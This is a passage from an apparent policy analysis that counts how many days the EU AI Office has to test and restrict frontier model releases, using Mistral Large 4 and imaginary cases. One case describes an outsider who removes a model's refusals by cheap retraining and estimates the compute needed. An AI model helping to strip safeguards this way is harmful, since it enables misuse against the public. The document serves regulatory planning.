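| 17 November (assumed) | The Commission's own test results | Request to mitigate the risk | −19 |

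An evaluation started on the day of the preview would have finished almost three weeks after the planned publication date of 27 October. Officials could still have requested a restriction without one, but to finish the hearing before 27 October they would have had to send Mistral a draft by Monday 12 October, six days after the preview opened. If Mistral had used the 15 business days that the Code allows for a late Model Report, the report would have arrived on the planned publication date.

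The August notice would have helped only if officials had used it to prepare. Even if they had consulted the Board and arranged access during training, a three-week test from 6 October would have produced results on 3 November, five days after publication. A two-week test would have produced them on 27 October, two days before publication. That would have left no time for a hearing, so the Commission would have had to rely on the exception for urgent cases and hear Mistral afterwards.

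Preparation in August would also have had a weaker legal basis. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch, so until 6 October the Commission would have had to rely on its lifecycle reading to demand safety results or access.

**Mistral kept training the model between the preview and publication.** ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that the company told customers on 6 October that reinforcement learning was "still in flight". It continued for three more weeks. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, from 28 per cent in the preview to 41 per cent in the published version. Journal du Net lists the preview lower, at 22.7 per cent, perhaps because of different settings. An official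 who tested only the preview would have underestimated a skill that is also useful in cyberattacks.

Mistral voluntarily gave some outsiders early access. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes a second, private API through which cybersecurity companies and state authorities could test the model's cyber abilities more thoroughly before publication. CNA reports that this version had fewer safety restrictions, which made it closer to what a determined user could make from the downloaded weights. The coverage names the security company Orange Cyberdefense and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among Mistral's partners, but not the AI Office. If the AI Office had joined the programme on the first day, it would have saved the two weeks allowed for consulting the Board and obtaining access.

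According to news.at, the company concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adapted its safeguards in response. Mistral's own tests found that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but that figure applies to the model before any retraining, which the licence allows. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Journal du Net that once the weights are published, nobody can ever cut off access, because copies will be all over the internet. He meant this as an advantage for customers, but it also means that 28 October was the last day an order could have had much effect.

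If Mistral Large 4 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, it falls outside the table. Mistral would not have had to submit a notice or Model Report, and the Commission could have tested the model only for compliance with the basic duties. The open-source exemption probably does not apply, because anyone who wants to sell access to the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, and the Guidelines define free licences narrowly. The AI Office could therefore still have requested the technical documentation.

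### A release with no public warning

The second developer, its model and its conduct are imaginary. The developer is based outside the EU, has not signed the Code, and publishes its weights in the same hour as its announcement. The case takes only its date, 5 October 2026, from a real event. The Straits Times reports that Reflection AI, an American company, announced an open-weight model called Beam that day. There is no evidence that Reflection AI breached any duty.

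Suppose the model is the developer's first in the EU and follows the earlier example of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips, with 72 days of pre-training and 60 days of refinement. Training would then have begun on 26 May. In the first four rows, the developer notifies the Commission two weeks after that date. In the last two, the Commission receives no notice.

| Earliest date | What the AI Office knows | Power it could use | Days left |
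|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June (assumed) | The estimated computation | Informal questions only, since the formal powers had not started | 118 |
| 2 August | The same | Request for information; decision to evaluate, open to dispute | 64 |
| 13 September (assumed) | Its own test results | Draft request to mitigate the risk or restrict the model | 22 |
| 28 September (assumed) | The developer's response | Request to hold back the weights | 7 |
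| 5 October, no notice | What the public announcement contains | Request for information; designation; testing of the downloaded files | 0 |
| 2 November, no notice (assumed) | Its own test results | Request to mitigate the risk; proceedings for a fine | −28 |

A public launch without warning does not matter much if the AI Office has had a notice since June, because officials could finish a test and a hearing a week before release. They would not know this unless they asked for the release date, and a newcomer could dispute every formal step before 5 October.

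Without a notice, officials have no time to intervene before release, and the developer may still have done nothing wrong, since not every release requires one. After publication, the AI Office can test the files without requesting access, so the last row uses four weeks rather than six.

The files also show how many parameters a model has, but not how much computation went into training it. CzechCrunch's *Nejambicióznější AI model Evropy se jmenuje podle tlusté kočky* gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3 and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese open-weight models larger than Mistral's. Whether such a model passed 10^25 FLOP depends mostly on how many of those parameters it uses at a time and how many tokens the developer trained it on, and only the developer can confirm the token count.

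Officials could get some warning of a release from public software. Developers often add support for a model to open-source programs beforehand so that people can run it on launch day. Programmers spotted code for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in a widely used library weeks before the company released them in April 2025. Such code can show a model's architecture and that its release is near, but not what the model can do. Officials could watch for it with very few staff and no legal power.

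### A smaller model with a dangerous speciality

For the third case, suppose that a company trains a language model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, largely on scientific texts. The model answers questions on many subjects, and the Guidelines' example of a general-purpose model is a text model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The company does not have to notify the Commission. To isolate the effect of the lower computation, assume the same dates as for Mistral, with an API on 6 October and the weights on 29 October. A week after the API opens, a biologist finds that the model gives detailed, accurate help with making a pathogen more dangerous, and reports this to the scientific panel.

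| Earliest date | What the AI Office knows | Power it could use | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | That an API has opened | Request for the technical documentation | 23 |
| 13 October (assumed) | The biologist's report | Designation on the Commission's own initiative; draft request to restrict the model | 16 |
| 20 October (assumed) | The panel's qualified alert | Draft designation | 9 |
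| 29 October | The weights are public | Testing of the downloaded files | 0 |
| 3 November (assumed) | The company's response to the draft | Designation, which starts the systemic-risk duties | −5 |
| 15 December (assumed) | The results of a Commission evaluation | Request to mitigate the risk | −47 |

The table follows the careful order, in which the Commission waits for the panel, hears the company for 10 working days, designates the model and then tests it. Designation then comes five days too late. If officials instead sent a draft designation on 14 October, the day after the biologist's report, without an alert, the hearing would end on 28 October and the Commission could decide that evening. The company would then have the systemic-risk duties for one day before publication, which is too little time to do the required assessment.

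On 14 October, the Commission could also send a draft request to restrict the model and hear the company on both drafts at once. The restriction would keep the model on the API while the designation made a proper evaluation possible. The difficulty is that on 28 October officials would have only one biologist's findings, whatever they had reproduced through the public API, and the company's reply. They could check a good deal through the API in two weeks, since they need no special access, but that is a short time to decide whether the model adds anything to what textbooks and other models already provide.

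The technical documentation is worth requesting on the first day. A company that plans to publish under a free licence might claim the open-source exemption in Article 53(2), but that exemption covers models whose weights are public, and the weights are not public during these 23 days. The documentation may still contain nothing about biology, because a company without systemic-risk duties does not have to test for biological risks.

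The AI Office could do less if either of two facts were different. If the company published the weights without opening an API first, the biologist would make the discovery after publication. If the company had built a model specifically for one scientific task, the Commission might have no power over it, as with the protein-design model ESM3.

### An outsider retrains published weights

In the fourth case, an outsider removes the refusals from a model someone else has published. Mistral Large 4 provides realistic numbers, though the outsider is imaginary. The published version uses about 52 billion parameters for each token. Suppose that the outsider retrains it on 10 million tokens of examples and goes through them ten times. The Commission's formula gives

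6 × 52 billion × 100 million ≈ 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

The outsider becomes a provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original total was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 7 × 10^24, more than 200,000 times what the outsider used. Even if the estimates of the original total and of the retraining were each wrong by a factor of ten, the outsider would still be below the limit.

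| Earliest date | What the AI Office knows | Power it could use | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | The developer's estimate of what the model can do without its safeguards, if the Model Report is on time | Request for tests of a retrained version; its own tests of one, given access to the weights | 23 |
| 29 October | The weights are public | None that reaches copies | 0 |
| 30 October (assumed) | A version without refusals is on a public site | None against the outsider as a model provider | −1 |
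| 20 November (assumed) | The original developer's reply to preliminary findings | Fine for inadequate mitigation, if the Commission can establish it | −22 |

The last row assumes that the Commission sends its preliminary findings on the day the modified version appears and gives the developer the minimum of 21 days to reply. A real case would take longer. A fine would not remove the modified version, and the Commission could impose one only if the original developer had failed in its own duties. A developer that had assessed the effects of retraining and reasonably found them acceptable would owe no fine.

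Harmless modifications also spread a model further than its developer expects. The official compressed version of Mistral Large 4 is about 610 gigabytes, and Mistral specifies four data-centre chips to run it. Unsloth, a company that publishes smaller versions of open models, soon offered files of between 233 and 378 gigabytes, according to Lautier. Some of these fit in the memory of a top-specification desktop Mac, though nobody has published measurements of how much quality the compression loses. The one-third rule does not apply because this compression involves little or no training. Yet it lets many more people run the model, so a Model Report based on the assumption that only companies with data centres could do so would be out of date within days.

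The licence gives Mistral some control that the Act does not give the Commission. Mistral can object to a company that sells access to a modified version without a commercial licence, but not to someone who modifies the model and runs it privately.

In the fourth case, officials therefore have no separate dates on which to act. They can address the outsider's retraining only by anticipating it before 29 October, with a test that removes the model's refusals and measures what the model can do without them.

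### Which input matters most

The cases differ in several ways at once, so it helps to take the training run from the second case and change one input at a time. Pre-training ends on day 72, and the developer is ready to publish on day 132. The notice arrives on either day 14 or day 72, which would be late for a run planned at this size. The evaluation takes either two or eight weeks. A cooperative developer opens access within a week of the decision, while one that resists delays access by another four weeks by asking for extensions and disputing the legal basis. The table shows how many days remain before publication once the write-up and hearing are done and the Commission can issue a request under Article 93.

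| Notice and developer | Two-week evaluation | Eight-week evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice, cooperative | 25 | −17 |
| Early notice, resisting | 25 | −17 |
| Late notice, cooperative | 11 | −31 |
| Late notice, resisting | −17 | −59 |

The length of the evaluation changes the date by 42 days in every row. None of the eight-week evaluations finishes in time, and even the most favourable, with no hearing, would produce its results three days after publication. The timing of the notice changes the date by 14 days if the developer cooperates and by 42 if it resists. Four weeks of resistance add four weeks of delay after a late notice but none after an early one, because officials can argue about access while the model is still in training and has little worth testing.

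By the same arithmetic, the longest test that fits is 39 days with an early notice. With a late notice and a cooperative developer, it is 25 days, which still allows the three weeks assumed in the four cases. With a late notice and a developer that resists, no test fits.

A larger cluster removes most of the benefit of early notice. With 100,000 chips, pre-training is almost over when the notice arrives on day 14. Officials then have time for a test of about 25 days if the developer cooperates, but no time for one if it resists, because they no longer have a long training period in which to settle the dispute.

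These figures assume that a resisting developer eventually opens access. If it refuses until it has published, the Commission gets no results, whenever the notice came and however short the planned test. But refusal would itself be an infringement and could support an interim measure. In the 20,000-chip example, the deadline for access would pass on day 28 if the notice came early and on day 86 if it came late, leaving time for a hearing and an order in both cases. On Mistral's calendar, the deadline would have passed on 20 October, nine days before publication, and the Commission would have had to issue its order before hearing the developer. The order would also rest on a disputed power.

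At the other extreme, a developer can promise not to publish until the evaluation is finished. An eight-week test is then no longer too long, and a late notice does much less harm. The developer's conduct changes the outcome more than any other input. The length of the test comes second, and it is the input that the Commission controls. The Commission can choose its tests, line up its experts and practise on models that are already public before it knows which developer will need testing next.
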